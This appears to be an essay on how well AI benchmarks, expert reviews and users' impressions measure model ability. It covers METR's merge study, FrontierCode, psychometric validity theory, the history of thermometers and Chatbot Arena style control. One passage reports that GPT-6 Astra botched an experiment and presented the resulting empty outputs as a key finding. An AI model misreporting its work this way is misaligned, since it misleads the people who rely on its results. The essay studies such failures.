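Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a model told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and Anthropic later reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. These are average scores rather than shares of mergeable changes. The share of changes that clear every blocker must be at least as high, since each of those changes can earn at most full marks.

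Opus 5.5 comes close to Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode but completes only about half as many freelance projects, so the size of a model's lead in one kind of work is a poor predictor of its lead in another. Rankings can also shift between versions of one benchmark. Among the eight models that Cognition compared on FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.83. If a benchmark and an outcome measure disagree by about that much, the difference may be due entirely to the choice of tasks.

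### When passing code is not fit to merge

Most coding benchmarks measure whether a program works by running automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows that project maintainers would not accept many AI-written changes that pass such tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took its cases from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in real open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave a reason.

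METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as the most that anyone could expect. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score would be 50%.

Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all attempted problems, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which a pass-or-fail score does not show.

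The study's limits mostly make the models look worse. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. But the maintainers did not penalise models for leaving out tests, as they might have in real life. METR found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when it included only the best models of their time.

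The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Lu and colleagues built FrontierCode partly in response to METR's findings, and its scores suggest that much stronger models still often write changes that a maintainer would refuse. These scores can't be used to update METR's 24-point gap, though, because FrontierCode uses harder tasks and no maintainer reads the models' code.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for valid solutions among changes that had failed the tests and found them for only 1 of 27 problems, but the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already checked for overly strict tests.

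The same gap between a good score and acceptable work appears outside programming. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by the standard for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a colleague had handed in the same work.

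In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who did not check the set-up might well have been impressed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

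### The objection that people still decide

Defenders of impressions can answer that all these measures also depend on somebody's opinion. Experts choose the better spreadsheet, evaluators imagine a client, and maintainers decide what counts as a blocker. In one FrontierCode task, the model had to send all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaved the same either way, but the change failed because printing them directly could cause trouble if someone later altered the function. That view is sensible, but it is a matter of judgement, and Lu and colleagues themselves call rubric design "inherently subjective".

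Grading in the Remote Labor Index is even closer to an impression. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists and largely gave them up, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

A few results are not open to the objection. Anthropic reports that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and software can check a formal proof line by line, regardless of its style. Most paid work has no such checker, so the objection holds for most of what people use AI for. The better defence of measured results is that their judges work under different conditions from people forming impressions.

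| Measure | Who or what judges | What they decide | Do they know whose work it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena vote | Any visitor | Which answer is better | No, until they have voted |
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | Which deliverable is better | Not officially, but style can reveal it |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained workers and subject experts | Whether a reasonable client would accept the work | They know which work is human |
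| FrontierCode | Tests and a language model | Whether the code meets the maintainers' criteria | Irrelevant to most checks |
| METR's study | Maintainers | Whether they would merge the change | No |

Hiding who or what produced the work removes one kind of halo effect, though arenas do this too, and it often works imperfectly. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that their experts could have recognised some models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which work is human, so a prejudice against AI could lower the scores.

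Asking a specific question probably matters more. "Would you merge this?" directs a maintainer to the code in front of them, but a maintainer asked "Is this a good model?" may also consider the model's tone, its price or a recent frustrating exchange with it. Mazeika and colleagues tell evaluators to judge as a client would, to keep their personal preferences out of the evaluation.

Real decisions would be even better evidence, but they are rarer than the benchmarks' names suggest. Clients paid for most of the human work in the Remote Labor Index, but nobody has offered them the AI versions. METR's maintainers knew that none of the code would be merged. Hong, Burnham and Bye do report one real decision. Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped the task from its evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work.

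Judges of finished work can also look for errors, and researchers can measure how often the judges are wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that called for a 3D model and a picture of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed these problems. FrontierCode tries to cheat its own grader with deliberately bad solutions before accepting a task. METR checked the maintainers themselves and found that these experts agreed with earlier decisions only 68% of the time, even when answering a clear question about a change of about 17 lines.

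Some published reliability figures are not reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work was unacceptable, and two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables instead, they agreed 56.9% of the time, where chance alone would produce 33%. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

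These conditions reduce contamination but don't eliminate it, and a careful survey or a blind vote could adopt several of them. Measured results therefore differ from impressions only in degree, but the difference is large enough to matter. A researcher can find out that METR's maintainers reject a third of good changes and adjust the results to account for it. Nobody can correct an impression of a model this way without some record of what the model got right.

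### What results leave out, and how slowly they arrive

The measures also have gaps that strengthen the case for impressions. Patwardhan and colleagues give the model a precise request and let it answer once. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and any other work that involves talking to a client or working in a team. Yet the most common complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra was that it didn't understand what people wanted, a fault that shows mainly in conversation. Cognition shortened its prompts so that models would have to infer more, and calls FrontierCode 2.0 its "best attempt yet to evaluate user experience". But the model still can't ask the maintainer a question, and nobody records how tiring the model was to work with.

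The military had similar trouble after it switched from training grades to hands-on tests. The National Research Council describes one for Marine riflemen in which live shooting made up a quarter of the total score. When the same men repeated the test, their two shooting scores correlated only 0.45. The recruits' aptitude scores correlated 0.51 with their land navigation scores but only 0.13 with their shooting scores. Whether the aptitude test looked valid therefore depended on how much weight the examiners gave each task. Someone also has to weight the tasks used to test AI models, and a tutor, a programmer and an accountant would weight them differently.

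Other results take too long to measure. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work such as search-engine optimisation from the Remote Labor Index because its success becomes clear only after a wait. It may take a year to find out whether merged code is easy to maintain. Measuring time saved requires people to do real work with and without AI, as in METR's randomised trial of developers. Meanwhile, the models change. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, so a year-long study would describe models that most people had stopped using. An experienced user, however, can form an opinion of a new release within days.

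Researchers usually save time by replacing the human judges with a language model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) scores GDPval tasks this way. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compares the AI's work with the expert's without being told which is which, and the researchers balance the order in which the two appear. These steps remove some obvious biases, but the model may still miss things a professional would notice. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, only slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another, but they still recommended human experts. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, and the Center also concluded that human judges remain necessary.

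## The case for combining several kinds of evidence

On the third view, users' impressions are one kind of evidence about a benchmark, along with test results, expert reviews and records of what people got done, and none of these is the standard for judging the others. Psychologists adopted a similar approach in the 1950s because they could not find a criterion more trustworthy than the test itself for many of the qualities they wanted to measure.

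### Constructs without an accepted criterion

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain figure are compulsively rigid. To check, the psychologist asks a psychiatrist to rate the same patients for rigidity. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter seems no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so there is no clear reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard. If several tests and the psychiatrist tend to agree, they probably all reflect some common factor.

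Any better criterion would raise the same question, so Cronbach and Meehl instead tied each construct to a network of predictions. In another of their examples, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, so the test is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition. The fraternity brothers' impressions support the test's validity, but the other findings would still be evidence for it if those impressions had disagreed with the test.

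Correlations can also set upper and lower limits on how much of the variance in a test's scores reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the variance in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60² = 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variance. A researcher could do the same for a coding benchmark by correlating its scores with something irrelevant, such as the length of the models' explanations, and with something relevant, such as maintainers' decisions to merge the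 models' code.

### Comparing traits across methods

Two measures can agree because they share a source of error. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about honesty, for example, reflects both people's honesty and how they tend to answer questionnaires. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

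One of their examples comes from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their peers and took word-association tests. This is part of the matrix, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, test | Honesty, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
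| Honesty, test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Peers' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but the correlation between peers' ratings and test scores was only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. If both methods worked, peers and tests would agree clearly about courtesy, and more closely than peers' ratings of the two traits agreed with each other. The children seem to have formed a general opinion of each classmate and used it to rate both traits. But the word-association tests were too unreliable to correlate strongly with anything, so the matrix doesn't show that the children were wrong about who was honest.

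Ratings did better in an assessment study that Fiske had analysed earlier. Staff and teammates rated each person on 22 traits, and each person also rated themselves. For 13 of the traits, Campbell and Fiske found that any two groups' ratings of the same trait agreed significantly better than their ratings of different traits. Staff and teammates agreed most, but the staff had access to the teammates' ratings. People who read other users' posts before trying a new model are in the same position as the staff.

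A researcher could check impressions of AI models this way by asking users to rate several models for coding and for writing, and by testing the models on both. If the coding ratings followed the writing ratings much more closely than they followed the coding test results, a halo effect would be a likely explanation.

Benchmarks share methods too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on 48 of them, leaving out eight that had formatting problems or hardly separated the models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its builders set out to measure. Two "reasoning" benchmarks often agreed no better than a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often agreed only weakly.

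Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. In a regression that included both, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a judge model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Arena-Hard and WildBench shared a judge model, which may partly explain any agreement between them on the order of two models.

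The method can also reveal a mislabelled test. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

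Desai and colleagues did not adjust for the possibility that a single general ability may raise a model's scores on almost everything. If it does, reasoning and knowledge might be hard to separate even with perfect tests. They also left out benchmarks that need human scoring, so they could not show how people's impressions would fit into the pattern.

### Validity as an argument, and a dissent

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences". The psychologist Samuel Messick built a unified theory of validity on this idea. He treated construct validity as including all the other kinds, so a test's content and its correlations with a criterion are both evidence of whether a particular interpretation and use of the scores is justified. One use of a test's scores can be justified even if another is not.

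Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising images. When researchers built a fresh test set for it, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The original test was a good guide to which model was better, but its scores overstated how well they would do on new images. Users' impressions may have the same strengths and weaknesses. For example, a programmer can often tell which of two models writes clearer code without being able to certify that either one's code is secure.

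In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to check whether models that score well on benchmarks also perform well on real patients' cases. Among the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% used public benchmarks based on medical exams. Examiners refined those exams over decades for human candidates, and there is no compelling reason to assume they work the same way for models. A hospital could compare a model's score on exam cases with its accuracy on the records of similar real patients. When Alaa and colleagues tested popular benchmarks against clinical data, they found significant gaps.

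In 1992 Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the unified view into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down every step in the reasoning from the score to the conclusion, then looks for evidence on the steps most likely to fail.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations cannot establish that. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age, but differences in reading skill do not cause differences in shoe size.

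Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, show that tests can seem valid when they are compared only with one another. They gave 17 language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. Scores on different questionnaires were related in the ways theory predicts. But the scores did not match what the models did when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods to people looking for a home, and some of the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative.

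The dissent is more about what validity is than how to establish it, so people still have to infer a model's coding skill from several kinds of evidence. But Borsboom and colleagues' definition gives a reason to prefer experiments that change one thing at a time. Feuer and colleagues ran one by putting a false statement in each answer without changing the style. The judge's scores fell by 13%, but they should have fallen much more if correctness were their main cause.

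Cronbach and Meehl took a similar check from earlier work, based on the effects of coaching. A test is a reasonable measure of what pupils can do if coaching that raises their scores also improves their schoolwork, and a poor one if only the scores rise. Developers similarly train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks, and users may be the first to notice if this raises scores without improving the models' work.

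### Two cases in which impressions came first

It may seem circular to build a test from people's impressions and then use it to overrule them, but scientists have done this successfully.

Cronbach and Meehl write that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Without that agreement, psychologists would have discarded the scale, as they had discarded reaction time. By 1955 they trusted the test more than the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists accepted the score and asked what had held back his schoolwork or distorted the teachers' opinions.

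Temperature measurement took much longer to develop, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. People first judged heat by touch. NYU lecture notes on the book describe the next step as the thermoscope, which could show which of two things was hotter but not by how much. To add a numerical scale, makers needed fixed points, and they tried melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory before settling on freezing and boiling water.

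People trusted these instruments partly because their readings mostly agreed with touch, but also used them to correct it. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water has the same temperature throughout. Chang's "principle of respect" is that a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but may contradict it.

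Different types of thermometer also gave different readings. In a table in NYU's notes, a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C, although all three match at 0°C and 100°C. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists would have needed a thermometer they already trusted. In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of one type still gave the same readings when he varied how they were made. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This consistency was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, but it did not prove that they were accurate.

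Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to develop a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, add that imperfect standards can support one another. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured very high temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. Scientists eventually dropped his method because several other methods agreed reasonably well with one another but not with his.

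Better instruments can still fail outside their working range. Johann Gmelin, who explored Siberia between 1733 and 1743, reported a temperature of −120°F, but the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. NYU's notes quote him as saying that the thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". A benchmark is outside its working range when every leading model gets nearly full marks, and users may then see differences that the scores don't show.

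### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People had good reasons to trust thermometers over touch. Different observers got the same readings, samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. Coding skill has no equivalent of a melting point, and nobody has a theory that explains benchmark scores as physics explains thermometer readings. Some benchmarks would also fail Regnault's check that instruments of the same type agree with each other, since Desai and colleagues found that safety tests with the same label often disagreed.

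Barwich and Chang quote the philosopher Eran Tal, who doubts that iteration can settle what well-being questionnaires measure. They reply that psychologists have used iteration successfully, for example when Charles Spearman combined several tests whose results agreed into a factor for general intelligence. But they concede that treating this factor as the measure of intelligence has been highly problematic. AI benchmarks seem closer to these psychological tests than to thermometers.

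AI developers can also train their models to do well on a benchmark or win votes, so a measure that was valid when it came out can stop being valid. Thermometers don't have this problem, because introducing a new one doesn't change the melting point of ice. And scientists had about two and a half centuries to get from the first thermometers to Lord Kelvin's absolute scale, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months.

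The comparison with intelligence tests has a different weakness. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, ask whether a construct means the same thing for a model as for a person, and point out that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers. Abilities that usually go together in people may also occur separately in models. A child who can solve very hard physics problems can usually understand what a teacher is asking for, but Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve such problems and still had great trouble understanding what it was being asked for. A high benchmark score is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss users' complaints than a high IQ score was to dismiss teachers' complaints. Even the psychologists may have been too confident, since the validity of IQ tests remained in dispute for decades.

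No benchmark score can show that users are wrong about whether they enjoyed working with a model. Similarly, thermometers replaced touch as a measure of temperature, but a reading can't show that someone is wrong to find a bath too hot.

### What benchmark builders check

Few benchmark builders collect much of the evidence that validity theory calls for. *Measuring what Matters* searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those papers.

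| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used human ratings for at least some of the scoring | 13.0% |

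Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid for logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension. They recommended measuring how much each skill contributes.

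The review covers academic papers, so these figures leave out most of the benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves. Some of the coding also required judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Is model A better at coding than model B?

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, of which model A passes 70 and model B passes 62. Someone concludes that A is better at coding and that their team should use it. Kane separates the steps in this argument, including scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Borsboom and colleagues' definition suggests adding a step about causes.

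| Step | What has to be true | What impressions can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A pass means that the code is good | Programmers who read the code may find faults that the tests miss |
| Generalisation | A would also lead on new runs and similar tasks | Very little, unless someone combines many people's trials |
| Extrapolation | The tasks represent real programming | Users can point out work that the tasks leave out |
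| Cause | A leads because it is more skilled | Unexpected failures on private problems can raise doubts |
| Decision | The lead matters more than other differences | Users know which model they prefer to work with |

Expert review can reverse a ranking based on test scores. If maintainers reviewed the code without knowing which model wrote it, and would merge half of A's passing changes but 60% of B's, A's 70 passes would yield 35 usable changes and B's 62 would yield about 37. This is plausible, since METR's maintainers found large differences in code quality between models whose code had passed the same tests.

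Generalisation depends on statistics. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of A's eight-point lead is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.067.

The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −5 to +21 points, so B could easily be the better model on tasks of this kind. With 1,000 tasks and the same pass rates, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points. A programmer who has tried each model on a dozen tasks has far less evidence than the original benchmark provides, however strong their impression is.

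Specific impressions are the most useful for checking whether benchmark results extrapolate to real use. If users complain that model A ignores a project's conventions or misreads vague requests, a researcher can add tasks that test for this. A researcher who hears only that model B feels smarter can't tell which part of the validity argument to examine.

Users can tell us less about why A leads. Its lead might come from leaked answers, a higher effort setting or better software around the model. A programmer who tries a private problem may notice that A does worse than expected, but will find it hard to tell whether the model or the tool that runs it is responsible.

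Users' preferences count directly when a team is deciding which model to adopt. The team may sensibly choose model B because it is less tiring to work with, even if model A is better at coding. That preference would be a good reason not to adopt A, but not a good reason to doubt that A is better at coding.

### When the evidence conflicts

One objection is that using all the evidence doesn't settle which is better when programmers prefer B and the tests favour A. Campbell and Fiske list three possible conclusions when two methods disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is really several different things. Cronbach and Meehl add that the study itself may have been flawed. With so many explanations available, someone could always explain away a result that counts against a favourite model or benchmark.

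Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes an interpretation after seeing the results to test the new one on fresh data. Mowshowitz, for example, took Astra's high alignment score on GDPx as evidence against the metric. Under their rule, his conclusion is a hypothesis that still needs testing. A researcher could check whether models with higher scores are any less likely to go beyond their instructions in a new set of real sessions. If they are, the metric deserves more credit than he gave it.

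Conflicting evidence can also produce a verdict when one source is more reliable than the other. Suppose that a benchmark picks the better of two models 80% of the time and a group of users does so 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that neither model is the favourite beforehand. If the benchmark favours A and the users favour B, the odds that A is better are

(0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 2.7 to 1,

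or a probability of about 73%. If another independent benchmark with the same 80% reliability also favours A, the probability rises to 91%. But if that benchmark always makes the same mistakes as the original one, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 73%. This is why the third view puts so much weight on evidence with different faults.

It is hard to know how reliable each source is, because that requires a record of earlier disagreements where someone later found out which source was right. Without one, the percentages are guesses, and people may choose them to suit the answer they want. If the sources seem equally reliable, the calculation gives even odds. It may then be better to test narrower claims separately, for example that A is better at self-contained problems and that B is better at changing a large existing program.

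People often have to decide before the conflict is settled, and the right decision then depends on how much harm a mistake would do. As Koyejo points out, a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot. It could use both models for a fortnight and switch later if it chose badly. A regulator often cannot run such a trial before a model reaches the public, and a mistake would harm other people. If a safety test and experienced users disagree about whether a model is dangerous, that is a good reason to delay approval until someone has found out why.

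## Whether a preference for length and formatting is a bias

In August 2024, the Chatbot Arena ranking looked wrong to many people who used the models every day. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model, and stood ten places above Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS, the research group that ran the arena, asked in *Does style matter?* why GPT-4o-mini did so well and why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". The votes of visitors who had read one pair of answers conflicted with the opinions of people who had worked with the models for weeks.

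The choice of questions is part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already second on the arena's separate ranking for hard prompts, and people who use a model for work probably ask harder questions than the average visitor. But GPT-4o-mini was fourth on the same list, so easy questions can't explain its success. LMSYS suspected that voters were responding to its writing style.

### How style control works

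For each vote, LMSYS counts four things in both answers: the length in tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), the headers, the bold phrases and the lists. It then compares the two counts, f_A and f_B, as a proportion of their total:

d = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS rescales these differences so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula that produces the ratings:

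P(A beats B) = logistic[(a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄].

Here a and b are the models' ratings, the z's are the four rescaled differences, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give the corresponding feature. A computer finds the ratings and weights together, and can separate them because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short answers to others. If models tend to win more often when their answer is the longer one, the weight on length goes up. The adjusted ranking uses only the ratings, which is equivalent to setting every z to zero, as if the two answers matched in style.

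LMSYS published these weights:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most. Adding it to the formula reduces the weight on lists by almost three-quarters. Long answers contain more lists, so the weight on lists in the formatting-only version includes some of the effect of length.

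With a weight of about 0.25, if models A and B are equally good and format their answers identically, but A's answer is longer by one standard deviation, A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.25)), or 56%. On the arena's scale, this advantage equals 0.25 × 400/ln(10), or about 43 points, which is more than the 39 points between first and 22nd place in the arena's ranking of November 2026. Even if B were 24 points better, it would win only about 47% of these contests. Few models write that much more than their rivals on average, so the usual effect on a model's rating is smaller.

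The adjustment changed the overall ranking as follows:

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

After adjusting for length and formatting on hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Adjusting for formatting alone helped Opus far more than adjusting for length alone, even though length has the largest weight. How far a model moves depends on both how unusual its habits are and how much voters care about them.

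The new order was closer to what experienced users had expected. This is only weak evidence that the order was right, because their complaint prompted the adjustment.

### Tone, and what the arena shows by default

In April 2025, the arena's researchers extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) by adding the number of emoji and the tone of each answer. A language model labelled tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had a weight of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Emoji made almost no difference once the formula included the other features. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

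Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult and a model that holds back fails the task. In such cases tone is part of the substance, so a formula that treats it only as style will misjudge the answer.

The adjustment lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4, and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison had been suspicious of the arena that spring because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, ranked 20th.

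Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that the arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025. When they copied the arena's method in October 2026, they adjusted for the four original features but not for tone. Other arenas make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

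As a result, the ratings that most people see no longer estimate how often voters actually prefer one model to another.

### Why the adjustment may remove quality

Suppose two models explain how to mend a leaking tap, and model A's answer is longer. The extra text might be padding that restates the question, or it might be a useful warning to turn off the water first. If voters choose A 56% of the time in either case, the record of lengths and votes is identical, so the formula produces the same weight and subtracts the same 43 points. This corrects the voters' mistake if the extra text is padding, but it removes credit that A earned if the text is the warning. Collecting more votes would make the weight more precise without showing which case is true.

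LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. In statistical terms, the quality of the content is an unobserved confounder, because it can affect both the length of an answer and the vote, and the formula does not include it.

A preference for longer answers is hard to classify as a bias when the extra length adds facts. Facts are content, and whether more of them improve an answer depends on whether the reader wanted them. The engineer Goedecke, who regards the preference as a bias, writes that voters "over-index on style". He treats length as a purely stylistic choice, even though he says longer answers seem better "by virtue of containing more facts".

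Economists usually assume the opposite, that people's choices reveal what is good for them. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) applies this assumption to arena votes, treating tone, readability and formatting as features that users may like or dislike. The value of the available models to the average user rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence, which Caoui measured partly by benchmark scores, accounted for 61% of this gain overall and 71% in coding. For practical advice, text that suited users better accounted for as much as 47% of the gain.

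These estimates show that style matters more for some requests than for others, which is a reason to doubt that one weight fits every kind of question. They can't show that the preference is sound, because Caoui measures value by votes and so counts a response as valuable even if bold type misled the voter into choosing it.

### A test on French votes

If voters' taste in style only distorts the ranking, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to other measures of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They reconstructed each answer as it stood when the user voted, and rated 116 models.

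They adjusted for formatting alone, and then for formatting, length and language together. In the fuller version, each standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a response's share of the vote from 50% to about 53%. The increase in odds was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words.

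A reader sees bold type at a glance but has to read the answer to notice its vocabulary. In conversations with more than one exchange, the figure for bold fell from 16% to 3%, while that for vocabulary fell only from 16% to 14%. Voters may rely on visible structure when they have little other information. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways.

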